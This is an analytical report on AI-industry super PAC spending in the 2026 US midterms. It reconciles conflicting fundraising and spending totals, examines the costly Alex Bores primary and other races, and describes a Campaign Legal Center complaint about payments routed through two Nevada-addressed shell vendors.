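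| Public First network | Unnamed donors; Anthropic, for non-election work only; Anthropic staff | 501(c)(4) and three super PACs | Stronger AI safeguards, with no preemption by a weaker federal law | Mostly federal |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | Super PAC | Elect Alex Bores | Federal |
| Dream NYC | Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Jane Street | Super PAC | Elect Alex Bores | Federal |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers and two education unions | Super PAC and 501(c)(4) | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Federal |
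| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Super PAC | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Federal |
| Meta's committees | Meta | State super PACs and a 527 group | Elect state candidates who share Meta's views | State |
| Joint California group | Google and Meta | Super PAC | Influence races for the California legislature | State |
| Innovation Council Action | Undisclosed | 501(c)(4) | Promote Trump's AI agenda and one set of federal rules | Federal; no known election spending |

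## How much money was there, and what do the published totals count?

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 midterms run from $24 million to $646 million. Few of them are wrong. They cover different groups, industries and dates, and they count the money at different points on its way from a donor's bank account to an ad. Five quantities are easy to confuse:

- Announced money is what a group says it has raised or plans to spend. It may include pledges that nobody has paid yet, and no agency checks it.
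- Received money is what a committee reports to the FEC as its receipts. These include gifts from donors, bank interest and money from other committees.
- Transferred money goes from one political group to another.
- Money held, or cash on hand, is a committee's balance on the last day of a reporting period.
- Money spent can mean everything a committee paid out, including transfers and legal fees, or only its independent expenditures for and against candidates.

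The two meanings of "spent" can produce very different totals. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the super PAC's FEC filing for 2025, lists $11.04 million in payments. None of that money bought ads about candidates. Leading the Future sent $10 million to Think Big and American Mission and $500,000 to Build American AI. The remaining $539,408 went to lawyers, consultants, polling and other running costs.

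Spending and fundraising totals also run through different dates, because committees report their ads much sooner than their donors. Transformer collects new filings every six hours, according to its *About This Tracker*, so its spending totals are nearly current, but its fundraising totals can be months old. On December 1, Transformer listed $2.51 million in ads by Building the Future and $0 raised. The ads had started in mid-October, but the fundraising figure only ran through September 30.

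### How adding receipts counts a gift twice

Marc Andreessen gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in February 2026, and between April and June the super PAC transferred $10 million to Think Big. Suppose Think Big then bought $250,000 of ads against Alex Bores, about the size of a $256,692 purchase that Transformer lists for March 16. Leaving aside the groups' other money, their accounts would look like this:

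| | Leading the Future | Think Big | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | $12.5 million | $10 million | $22.5 million | One donor gave $12.5 million |
| Paid out | $10 million | $0.25 million | $10.25 million | Think Big bought $0.25 million of ads |
| Held | $2.5 million | $9.75 million | $12.25 million | The groups have $12.25 million left |

The sum of the receipts is $10 million too high because it counts the same $10 million twice, as part of Andreessen's gift and as Think Big's income. Adding up the payments also counts transferred money twice. Only the balances add up correctly, as long as they are for the same day, since a dollar can be in only one account at a time. The new money a network took in is the sum of its members' receipts minus the transfers between them.

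Even careful trackers can count transfers within a network twice. In early December, Citation Needed put the Leading the Future network's combined fundraising at $80.8 million: $75.1 million for the parent, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. NOTUS reported in January that $5 million of Think Big's money had come from the parent, so only Ron Conway's $500,000 was new. In July, Citation Needed gave a combined total of $75.8 million, which leaves out the transfer. The December total would have been about $116 million if it had included all $40 million that Leading the Future sent to the two arms by the end of June.

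The totals for groups in the Public First network also overlap. Of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September, $15.4 million came from Public First Action. About $4 million more came from the Public First super PAC in the first half of the year, according to filings that Axios and others reported. Adding up what all three groups raised therefore counts more than $19 million twice.

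### What Leading the Future claimed and what it reported

By late October 2025, Leading the Future had announced that it had "raised" $100 million, according to Axios, but donors had given the super PAC only $50.1 million. The $100 million was about what backers had committed at its launch. In January 2026, the group told NOTUS that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in 2025 and still had $70 million. In April, its total for the network exceeded $140 million, Axios reported.

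The FEC filings show much smaller amounts. The super PAC received $50.3 million in 2025, including $210,579 in bank interest. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, $50.8 million, which probably includes Conway's gift to Think Big. With the $250,000 that Joe Lonsdale's company gave American Mission, the three super PACs received about $51 million from outside the network. About $74 million of the claimed $125 million does not appear in their filings.

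Some of the $74 million may have gone to Build American AI, which does not report to the FEC, but the cash balances suggest this cannot be the whole explanation. The super PACs had $49.6 million at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, so the nonprofit side would have had about $20 million of the $70 million the group claimed. If donors had paid the full $74 million, the nonprofit side would have had to spend about $54 million in less than five months. The network's campaign for a national AI law, its main public effort in that period, cost $10 million.

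Unpaid pledges would explain the gap better. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, and the group was expecting the same from Greg and Anna Brockman. The April total also supports this explanation. Leading the Future received $25 million in the first quarter, but its claimed total rose from $125 million to only a little over $140 million. If the group had already had the full $125 million in the bank, the new total should have been about $150 million. A breakdown from the group would settle the question. The Brockmans' second $25 million never came, so if both claims included it, both overstated what the group had received.

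The super PAC's own accounts fit together well:

| Period | Received | Sent to affiliates | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 15 to December 31, 2025 | $50.3 million | $10.5 million | $39.3 million |
| January to March 2026 | $25 million | $13 million | About $51 million |
| April to June 2026 | No large gifts | $20 million | $31.5 million |

NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit Build American AI $5 million in 2025, but the filing lists a single donation of $500,000, on October 9. The $5 million figure also conflicts with the year-end balance of $39.3 million that NOTUS reported for the super PAC, because a gift that large would have left it with less than $35 million.

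The nonprofit Build American AI had about $50 million on August 31, 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Unless Leading the Future sent it a large sum over the summer, nearly all of that money came from donors whose names are not public. If so, the April claim would look more reasonable. Outside donors gave the network's super PACs about $76 million, and the nonprofit's $50 million would bring the total to about $126 million, not counting anything the nonprofit had already spent.

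The $31.5 million that Leading the Future reported in July was its balance on June 30, and the network as a whole had more. *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (Duong, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, reports that Think Big had spent $15.7 million and American Mission $10 million on elections by July 28. The two had taken in nearly $41 million by the end of June, so together they had up to $15 million left, before subtracting running costs.

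Leading the Future seems to have paid for its general election campaign with money it already had. In early December, Citation Needed listed $75.1 million raised by the parent, the same as at the end of March, and no large gift after February 11. By then the network had spent $37.6 million on 243 independent expenditures in federal races. That is about half of what outside donors had given its super PACs and just over a quarter of the $140 million it had claimed. Citation Needed also listed the network's remaining cash as $0, but the known gifts, transfers and ads do not account for more than $30 million, so the zero may be missing data.

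The $37.6 million leaves out state races. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida and spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### The $265 million figure

No known published source gives a total of $265 million for AI money in the midterms. That figure equals the $125 million Leading the Future claimed in January plus the $140 million it claimed in April. Adding them would count the 2025 money twice, because the $140 million is a running total.

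A reader could easily make that mistake from The Blaze's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026). After giving the $140 million total, its reporter wrote that the latest donations "have added to the $125 million raised in 2025." (The article also lists Bores among the candidates the group supported, when it was spending millions to defeat him.)

Another possibility is that the $265 million was confused with a crypto figure. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025) reported that several crypto super PACs had around $263 million in October 2025, based on filings and public statements. The similar numbers are the only evidence for either explanation.

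### What Public Citizen's $517 million includes

Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, released on June 30, 2026, counts $517 million in corporate election money, using FEC data through March 31. The total consists of gifts of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and hybrid PACs. Public Citizen calls these gifts corporate spending. The corporations had spent the money, but the groups that received it had not necessarily bought any ads yet.

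The count covers every industry, and AI is a small part of it:

| Sector | Corporate gifts | Part that went to the sector's own super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto | $189 million | $82 million to Fairshake |
| Big Tech and AI | $60 million | $50 million to Leading the Future |
| Online betting | $46 million | $43 million to Win for America |
| All other industries | $223 million | Not applicable |

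Big Tech and AI companies gave about 12 percent of the total, including $6 million to MAGA Inc. The count also includes donations made well before the midterm campaign, such as the $5 million that Tools for Humanity, the company behind Sam Altman's eye-scanning device, gave MAGA Inc. a few days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

Ten companies gave $262 million, half of the total. Andreessen Horowitz gave the most, $51.65 million, followed by the crypto companies Ripple ($49.6 million), Crypto.com ($38.6 million) and Coinbase ($35.2 million). Next were the Winklevoss twins' crypto businesses ($25.7 million), the betting companies FanDuel ($21.5 million) and DraftKings ($20 million), and the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald ($10 million). Blockchain.com and Tools for Humanity gave $5 million each. Only Andreessen Horowitz and Tools for Humanity have much to do with AI, and both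 are also involved in crypto.

Several kinds of AI money are missing from the count:

- Personal gifts, such as those from the Brockmans.
- Gifts to nonprofits that do not name their donors. Public Citizen noted that Anthropic's first $20 million for Public First Action was not in FEC records.
- Money for state races, such as Meta's $65 million. Public Citizen wrote that Meta "is spending" this sum, but Meta's groups had barely started.

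Business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta and Microsoft, also keep their donors secret. Public Citizen is therefore right that the true corporate total must be higher than $517 million, and we can't calculate the AI industry's share of all corporate election money from the report.

### Did the firm or its founders give the $50 million?

The $50 million that Public Citizen credits to Andreessen Horowitz is the same money that Citation Needed lists under the two founders' names.

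Leading the Future's filing for 2025 shows this for the first half of the money. It lists a $25 million gift from A16Z Capital Management, LLC on August 22, and two entries on the same date for $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, labeled "partnership attribution." Committees use such entries to divide a partnership's gift among its partners. The filing's total for contributions is $50.1 million, the sum of the firm's $25 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000. The total would have been $75.1 million if the founders had given another $25 million themselves.

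The filing for 2025 does not cover the second half, which dates from February 2026, but the firm and its founders cannot each have given $50 million. Leading the Future had raised $75.1 million by the end of March, and subtracting the gifts from the Brockmans and Perplexity leaves $50 million.

Public Citizen's sector figures depend heavily on whether a gift is attributed to a company or to individuals. If it had treated the $50 million as the founders' personal money, as it did with the Brockmans' gifts, its total for Big Tech and AI would have been about $10 million instead of $60 million. Duong attributed the Brockmans' gifts to OpenAI, writing of the company's "spending on Leading the Future," although OpenAI says it gave the group nothing.

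Public Citizen and Duong also cite a New York Times figure of $115.5 million for Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. That total includes their gifts to other political groups, including MAGA Inc., and less than half of the money went to Leading the Future.

### The August update

In late August, Public Citizen added second-quarter filings, which raised its total by $129 million, or about 25%, to $646 million. The main recipients of the additional money were Win for America, MAGA Inc. and Americans for Prosperity, a group associated with the Koch brothers, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Leading the Future received no large gifts in that quarter, and there was no sign that AI companies had given much more.

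### How the totals compare

The Campaign Legal Center tried to count only AI money. Its total of more than $180 million, published on September 29, covers gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits connected to the industry. Public Citizen left out personal gifts and money for nonprofits. The center names OpenAI as a donor, which conflicts with the company's denial.

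The center's total almost exactly matches the sum of three known items: about $76 million for Leading the Future's super PACs, $40 million from Anthropic and $65 million from Meta. The center may have reached its total differently. If it did use these three, the total includes $40 million that Anthropic had barred from use in elections and $65 million of which Meta's groups had spent very little by the summer.

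CNBC reported in July that the two biggest AI networks had raised more than $200 million, a figure that came from the groups themselves. It matches the totals they claimed separately, $140 million for Leading the Future and $80 million for Public First Action. Outsiders can confirm only part of either sum. In April, for example, Public First Action's Brad Carson said the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand, but its only disclosed donor had given $20 million, and its three super PACs together held less than $3 million.

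Other totals combine AI with crypto. The Nation (2026) reported in May that super PACs funded by the two industries had amassed more than $321 million. Duong found that eight of them had spent over $100 million on congressional elections by late July. Leading the Future's arms spent about $26 million of that, and crypto groups spent the rest. Public First's super PACs were not among the eight.

Counts of spending on federal candidates are much lower than any of the fundraising totals. The two AI networks had spent nearly $24 million by late May, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms* (Goddard, 2026). All AI-focused super PACs together had spent $43.3 million by June 22, the day before the New York primary, according to OpenSecrets data in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026). The second count covers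 more groups, but much of the increase came from the fight over Bores. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries by the time they ended, according to FEC records analyzed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

In early September, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reported a total of more than $28 million for Leading the Future alone. The final figure was $37.6 million, so the network did about three-quarters of its federal election spending before the last two months of the campaign.

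| Amount | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 million | Data to March 31 | Public Citizen | Corporate gifts to super PACs and hybrid PACs, all industries |
| $646 million | Data to June 30 | Public Citizen | The same, with another quarter added |
| Over $321 million | May 21 | The Nation | Money amassed by crypto and AI super PACs |
| Over $200 million | July 9 | CNBC | Money the two biggest AI networks said they had raised |
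| Over $180 million | September 29 | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies and individuals to super PACs and nonprofits |
| Over $140 million | April | Axios | Money Leading the Future said its whole network had raised |
| $75.1 million | Early December | Citation Needed | Money the Leading the Future super PAC had raised |
| Over $100 million | July 28 | Duong | Independent expenditures by eight crypto and AI groups |
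| Nearly $24 million | Late May | New York Times, quoted by Goddard | Spending by the two AI networks |
| $43.3 million | June 22 | OpenSecrets, in Michigan Public | Spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races |
| At least $44 million | End of June | CNBC | Spending by the two biggest AI groups on 40 House and Senate candidates |
| $50.7 million | October 29 | Sledge | Spending by the two AI networks in the primaries |
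| Over $28 million | Early September | Moore | Independent expenditures by Leading the Future's arms |
| $37.6 million | Early December | Citation Needed | Independent expenditures by the Leading the Future network, whole campaign |

The spending rows overlap, so they can't be added together to get a grand total. The $50.7 million for the primaries includes most of Leading the Future's $37.6 million, as well as money that Public First spent against Leading the Future in the same races.

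## How was the money spent in the primaries?

The two main AI networks spent $50.7 million on the federal primaries, most of it in competitive races. Sledge found that $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. The $50.7 million excludes spending by smaller AI groups and spending on state races. The Arizona Capitol Times reported that the Tech Oversight Project had counted more than $20 million in state races by mid-August, mostly from Meta and Google.

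Outside that district, both networks' candidates nearly always won. By July 9, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one had lost, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

These records are less impressive than they look, because many of the candidates were going to win anyway. In New York, Think Big supported Representatives Joe Morelle and Ritchie Torres in primaries that City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) called relatively uncompetitive. Citation Needed found that Think Big spent $1.1 million on Torres over the whole campaign. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) found that safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests that crypto and AI super PACs entered, counting both primaries and general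 elections, but only 18 percent of their spending. White thinks the groups use such races to buy or reward loyalty and are "padding their win rate."

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, 35, is a New York state assemblyman who used to work for Palantir, Joe Lonsdale's old company. He co-sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. The final law is weaker than the version he pushed for.

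In October 2025, he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the House. The 12th District runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is so Democratic that the June primary was almost certain to decide who went to Congress.

Bores soon became Leading the Future's main target. In an early ad, the network argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," Michigan Public reported.

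One new member of the House could not do much to the industry, and Molly White told NPR that a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, said Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would come after them if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know that it would support them if they did.

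### How the spending grew

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Think Big had spent $1.1 million on TV ads and messages against Bores by February 19, when Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race with $450,000 to support him. By early June, Transformer listed $4.17 million in spending against him and $5.5 million for him.

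The money paid for television ads, online ads and a lot of mail. On May 28 alone, Think Big bought about $650,000 of television and $268,000 of digital advertising against Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. The next day, Jobs and Democracy PAC bought $313,000 of television and digital ads for him. Dream NYC, a smaller super PAC that got most of its early money from one Anthropic employee, ran an ad about Think Big's funders.

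Most of the money for Bores came very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, gives a running total of $3.9 million for the race. The PAC ultimately spent about $13 million or more, so it must have spent at least $9 million in the last two weeks.

His opponents used this help against him. At a debate in early June, Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, suggested that Bores would be beholden to the tech interests supporting him, Fortune (2026) reported. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores replied in a statement to Fortune that the race had begun with AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop him.

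The companies' employees were less neatly divided than their leaders. By early June, Anthropic's staff had given $186,000 to Bores's own campaign, and OpenAI's staff had given it $57,500 while OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the ads against Bores.

### Why the totals for this race differ

Published counts consistently put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at a little over $8 million. Their figures for the other side range from $11 million to $19 million, mainly because the counts cover different groups.

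Sledge's $21.3 million total covers only the two big networks. Subtracting the other network's $8.1 million leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also gives roughly $13 million. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, credits Public First with about $15 million.

Dream NYC's money probably explains why Jobs and Democracy PAC is sometimes said to have spent $15 million on Bores rather than $13.2 million. Dream NYC (2026) reported a running total of $1.67 million to the FEC on June 11, and adding that to $13.2 million gives nearly $15 million. If the higher figure came about this way, it is too high for Jobs and Democracy PAC alone, which spent about $13 million. Dream NYC is not part of the Public First network, but it has ties to Anthropic, and both PACs' filings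 name the same treasurer. A treasurer can work for many committees, so this does not show that the two were run together.

The broader counts fit this explanation. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of around $18 million from Anthropic-linked super PACs and Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back. Adding You Can Push Back's $3.3 million to the $15 million would give just over $18 million. Rogelberg's $19 million covers all the super PACs that favor AI safety rules, including Guardrails Alliance, which bought an estimated $285,000 of ads for Bores in mid-June, according to Citation Needed. The lowest figure, around $11 million, comes from West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* and may leave out the last filings.

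| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups counted on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | About $13.2 million (by subtraction) | About $8.1 million | Public First network |
| NOTUS | Roughly $13 million | Roughly $8 million | Public First network |
| Stan | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | Public First, probably with Dream NYC |
| City & State | Around $18 million | Roughly $8 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's |
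| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All super PACs favoring AI safety rules |

These counts exclude ads about Lasher. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher, who used to work for him. Nuestro PAC had spent more than $3 million attacking Lasher by June 19. City & State suspected a connection to the AI fight because one of Nuestro's donors had received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The link is thin, but the attack ads helped Bores whatever their motive.

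With those two groups included, super PACs spent about $22 million in ways that helped Bores and $18 million in ways that helped Lasher. The ad-tracking firm AdImpact ranked the contest the second most expensive House primary on record, behind one in Kentucky earlier in the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

### Lasher's win and what each side made of it

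Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Bores got 35 percent and Schlossberg 11 percent. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul supported Lasher, and Rogelberg notes that he was the favorite.

He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so voters who preferred him to Bores were not voting against AI regulation. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

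When Axios asked Leading the Future about the result, its co-leader Josh Vlasto did not celebrate and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, took this restraint as a sign that the group knew it had not beaten Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

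Calvin may be right that the attacks made Bores famous. But Bores also had $19 million of supportive advertising and eight months to introduce himself to voters, and we can't tell from his rise in the polls how much each contributed. Vlasto's silence is weak evidence too, since he had little reason to celebrate a win by another RAISE Act sponsor.

Public First had spent about $20 million in all races by the end of June, around two-thirds of it on its one losing candidate. Kovacevich said the network had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Two weeks after the loss, Public First co-founder Brad Carson told CNBC that the group planned to be in 50 to 60 races by November.

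Moore (2026) reported in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that Bores blamed "AI oligarchs" who he said had spent "over $10 million" to make an example of him. His figure is higher than the $8.1 million in the filings and closer to what the donors first pledged. "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them," Bores said, adding that they had instead learned how ready people were to push back.

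State legislators might still conclude that it is safe to vote for AI rules but risky to become known for them. Leading the Future spent heavily against the lawmaker who had led the push for the RAISE Act but did not target a co-sponsor running for the same seat.

On the same day in Utah, however, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary after campaigning openly against AI super PAC money. He had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

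### Illinois, North Carolina and Texas

Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat running in Illinois's 2nd District, was the only candidate backed by Leading the Future who had lost by July. The rival group Guardrails Alliance (2026), using FEC data, lists $1.43 million in AI-aligned spending to support him. Leading the Future's network spent $1.14 million on Melissa Bean in the state's 8th District, where she won the Democratic nomination against several candidates to her left.

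In North Carolina, the networks backed candidates in different primaries, and both candidates won. Leading the Future spent six figures on ads for Laurie Buckhout, who won a crowded Republican primary (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. That was more than three times what it spent on Bores in the same quarter.

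In Texas, retirements and a new district map had left many House seats open. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, concentrated on these races, where newcomers have no record in office and an outside group's ads can have more influence. If nobody wins a majority in a Texas primary, the top two candidates meet in a runoff, held on May 26 in 2026. The Texas Tribune found that seven candidates had received more than $2.8 million from AI super PACs by the early weeks of the runoff campaign.

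| Texas candidate | Party | Network | Spending reported in spring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | Republican | Leading the Future | $747,000 | Nominated |
| Tom Sell | Republican | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Nominated after a runoff |
| Jessica Steinmann | Republican | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Nominated |
| Jace Yarbrough | Republican | Leading the Future | Almost $130,000 | Nominated after his runoff opponent withdrew |
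| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Public First | Almost $480,000 | Nominated after a runoff |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Public First | $234,000 | Nominated |
| Colin Allred | Democrat | Public First | Almost $150,000 | Nominated after a runoff |

(The results for Sell and the three Public First candidates follow from CNBC's July count, which lists Jackson and Bores as the only losses.)

The money most plausibly mattered for Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. The case is weaker for Sell, because American Mission started spending on him only after he had won 40 percent of the vote in the first round, more than double any opponent's share.

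The two networks' candidates sometimes agreed about AI. Allred, a former representative, wanted a federal framework that would leave state laws in place, which is close to Public First's position. But Mealer, another Public First candidate, took a position that Leading the Future could also have supported. She told the Tribune that she wanted uniform rules across the country and would help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls on Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens."

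### Ads that leave out AI

The Tribune found that most ads by AI super PACs in Texas did not mention AI, much as Fairshake's ads in 2024 had rarely mentioned crypto. American Mission's ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior." Its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China." An ad for Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation," support the police and make life more affordable.

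One reason is that AI is unpopular. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits. An ad presenting a candidate as friendly to the AI industry could easily lose that candidate votes.

The Tribune describes the PACs on both sides as using generic names and running ads about subjects other than AI. AI's unpopularity can't fully explain this, because it should have encouraged Public First to talk about AI as much as possible. Voters' priorities explain it better. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI came 29th, even though it had risen in importance more than any other issue. A group that wants to win a Republican primary gains more from praising Trump than from explaining AI safety rules.

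The networks were more direct with reporters. Zac Moffatt, Leading the Future's other leader, told Fox News that its candidates "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI." Carson had said that everyone has a view on AI, yet his network, Public First, also supported candidates with ads on other subjects.

New York was different because Bores had made AI regulation central to his campaign. Both sides talked about it there, and the winner had promised not to listen to either side.

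When the ads don't mention AI, a victory is weak evidence of what voters want done about it, but the candidates know who paid for the ads. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told the Tribune that lawmakers would probably listen to the industry and might be afraid to anger it. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, expected less change in anyone's views because the PACs were mostly choosing people who already agreed with them.

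## Can the public see where the money went?

FEC filings usually show which candidate a super PAC supported, how much it spent, and whether it bought television, mail or online ads. They are less reliable in showing where the money came from and who ended up with it. A donor can give to a nonprofit, which then passes the money to a super PAC under the nonprofit's name. A super PAC can also pay a single company, which then hires the firms that film the ads, run the polls and print the mail.

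In 2026, the Public First network used the first arrangement. Leading the Future's arms, Think Big and American Mission, used the second, and a watchdog group told the FEC that this broke the law.

### Two companies with Nevada mailboxes

In a complaint filed on May 5, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges that both super PACs broke federal law by reporting payments to two shell companies instead of to the firms that did the work. The law requires a political committee to report the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment (52 U.S.C. § 30104(b)(5)(A)). The center also filed against the PACs' treasurers, including Josh Vlasto.

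| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reported by the end of April 2026 | $6.72 million | $4.37 million |
| Amount paid to one company | $6.50 million (96.8%) | $4.12 million (94.4%) |
| Company | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Registration | Delaware, October 30, 2025 | Delaware, October 30, 2025 |
| Address | Mailbox rental shop in Sparks, Nevada | Mail center in Reno, Nevada |
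| Other known clients | None | American Mission Florida |

(In one place the complaint gives $4.15 million for Summit Ridge, but only $4.12 million fits the percentage.)

Lantern received all the money that Think Big spent on ads about candidates, plus about $1.5 million for other work. Think Big reported paying Lantern for research, polling, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Campaigns normally hire different specialists for these jobs. The center finds it implausible that a company a few weeks old, with no website and no public contact details, did them all.

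Sharing a consultant with a candidate can turn an independent ad into an illegal contribution. If the super PAC doesn't name the consultants it uses, outsiders can't check whether it shares any with a candidate or whether it is paying firms that belong to its own leaders.

In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the center suggests that the vendors may have wanted to stay anonymous because opposing AI regulation is controversial and because politicians press consultants to work for only one party, while Leading the Future supports both. The practice isn't limited to AI groups. The center filed similar complaints against Lead Left PAC, which ran ads in Democratic primaries, and against the Texas congressional candidate Brandon Herrera, whose campaign paid over 99 percent of its 2026 spending to one entity that the center could not find in any state's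 corporate records.

A separate company can also have a lawful purpose. The Center for Public Integrity's *Is pro-Bush super PAC obscuring spending* reports that in 2012, some members of a polling firm worked for Mitt Romney's campaign while others reportedly worked through an LLC for the super PAC supporting him, so that the firm could legally do both jobs. That could explain why one vendor would set up a separate company, but not why a super PAC would send nearly all its money through one.

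The evidence in the complaint is circumstantial. The shared registration date and similar addresses suggest that the same people set up both companies, but the center did not identify any owner, employee or subcontractor. Delaware does not require an LLC to name its owners publicly.

### More than $30 million by October

The sums grew quickly after the complaint. By late October, Sledge had found that more than $30 million, most of the network's 2026 spending, had gone through the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of his article, gives $17.4 million for Summit Ridge and $21.3 million for Lantern, which would total $38.7 million.

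The $21.3 million figure for Lantern may be too high. Think Big's known income was only about $20.5 million, and the two AI networks together spent exactly $21.3 million on the Alex Bores race, so someone may have confused the two numbers. The total would still be more than $30 million if Think Big kept paying for all its ads through Lantern, because the $15.7 million it had spent on elections by late July and the Summit Ridge payments add up to $33 million.

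Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. As far as is known, it has not named the companies' owners or the firms they hired.

### How the FEC has treated subcontractors

Campaigns can often legally leave subcontractors out of their spending reports. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said the campaign did not have to list what its media firm paid others while carrying out its contract. The commission relied on the facts that the firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, that the two had negotiated at arm's length, and that the firm expected to have other clients.

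The center's complaint cites later cases in which the FEC did expect a campaign to name the final recipient:

- Steve Stockman's campaign paid vendors through a firm that one of its own officials helped to run from campaign headquarters. The FEC found that the two were not separate enough, and the case ended in a 1998 settlement.
- Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid for phone-bank services through his ad firm to hide his link to a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. He settled in 2002.
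- Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator who supported her. It settled in 2017.

Stockman's case is the closest to this one because it depended on whether the vendor was really independent. Lantern and Summit Ridge also seem to fail the part of the Mondale test that concerns other clients. But the FEC knew who ran Stockman's vendor and where it worked, and the center has no such evidence about Lantern or Summit Ridge.

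A more recent case had the opposite outcome. The center had accused Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committees of hiding payments behind two firms, including one that campaign officials had apparently created. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint. They held that a committee must name subcontractors only if the company it pays is "merely a conduit" for someone else. They also took the center's 2021 petition to the FEC for a broader reporting rule as a sign that the existing rule was unclear.

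The Campaign Legal Center sued the FEC over the dismissal, alleging that the committees had concealed who received more than $750 million (Campaign Legal Center, 2022). The case was still pending when the center filed its complaint about the AI groups.

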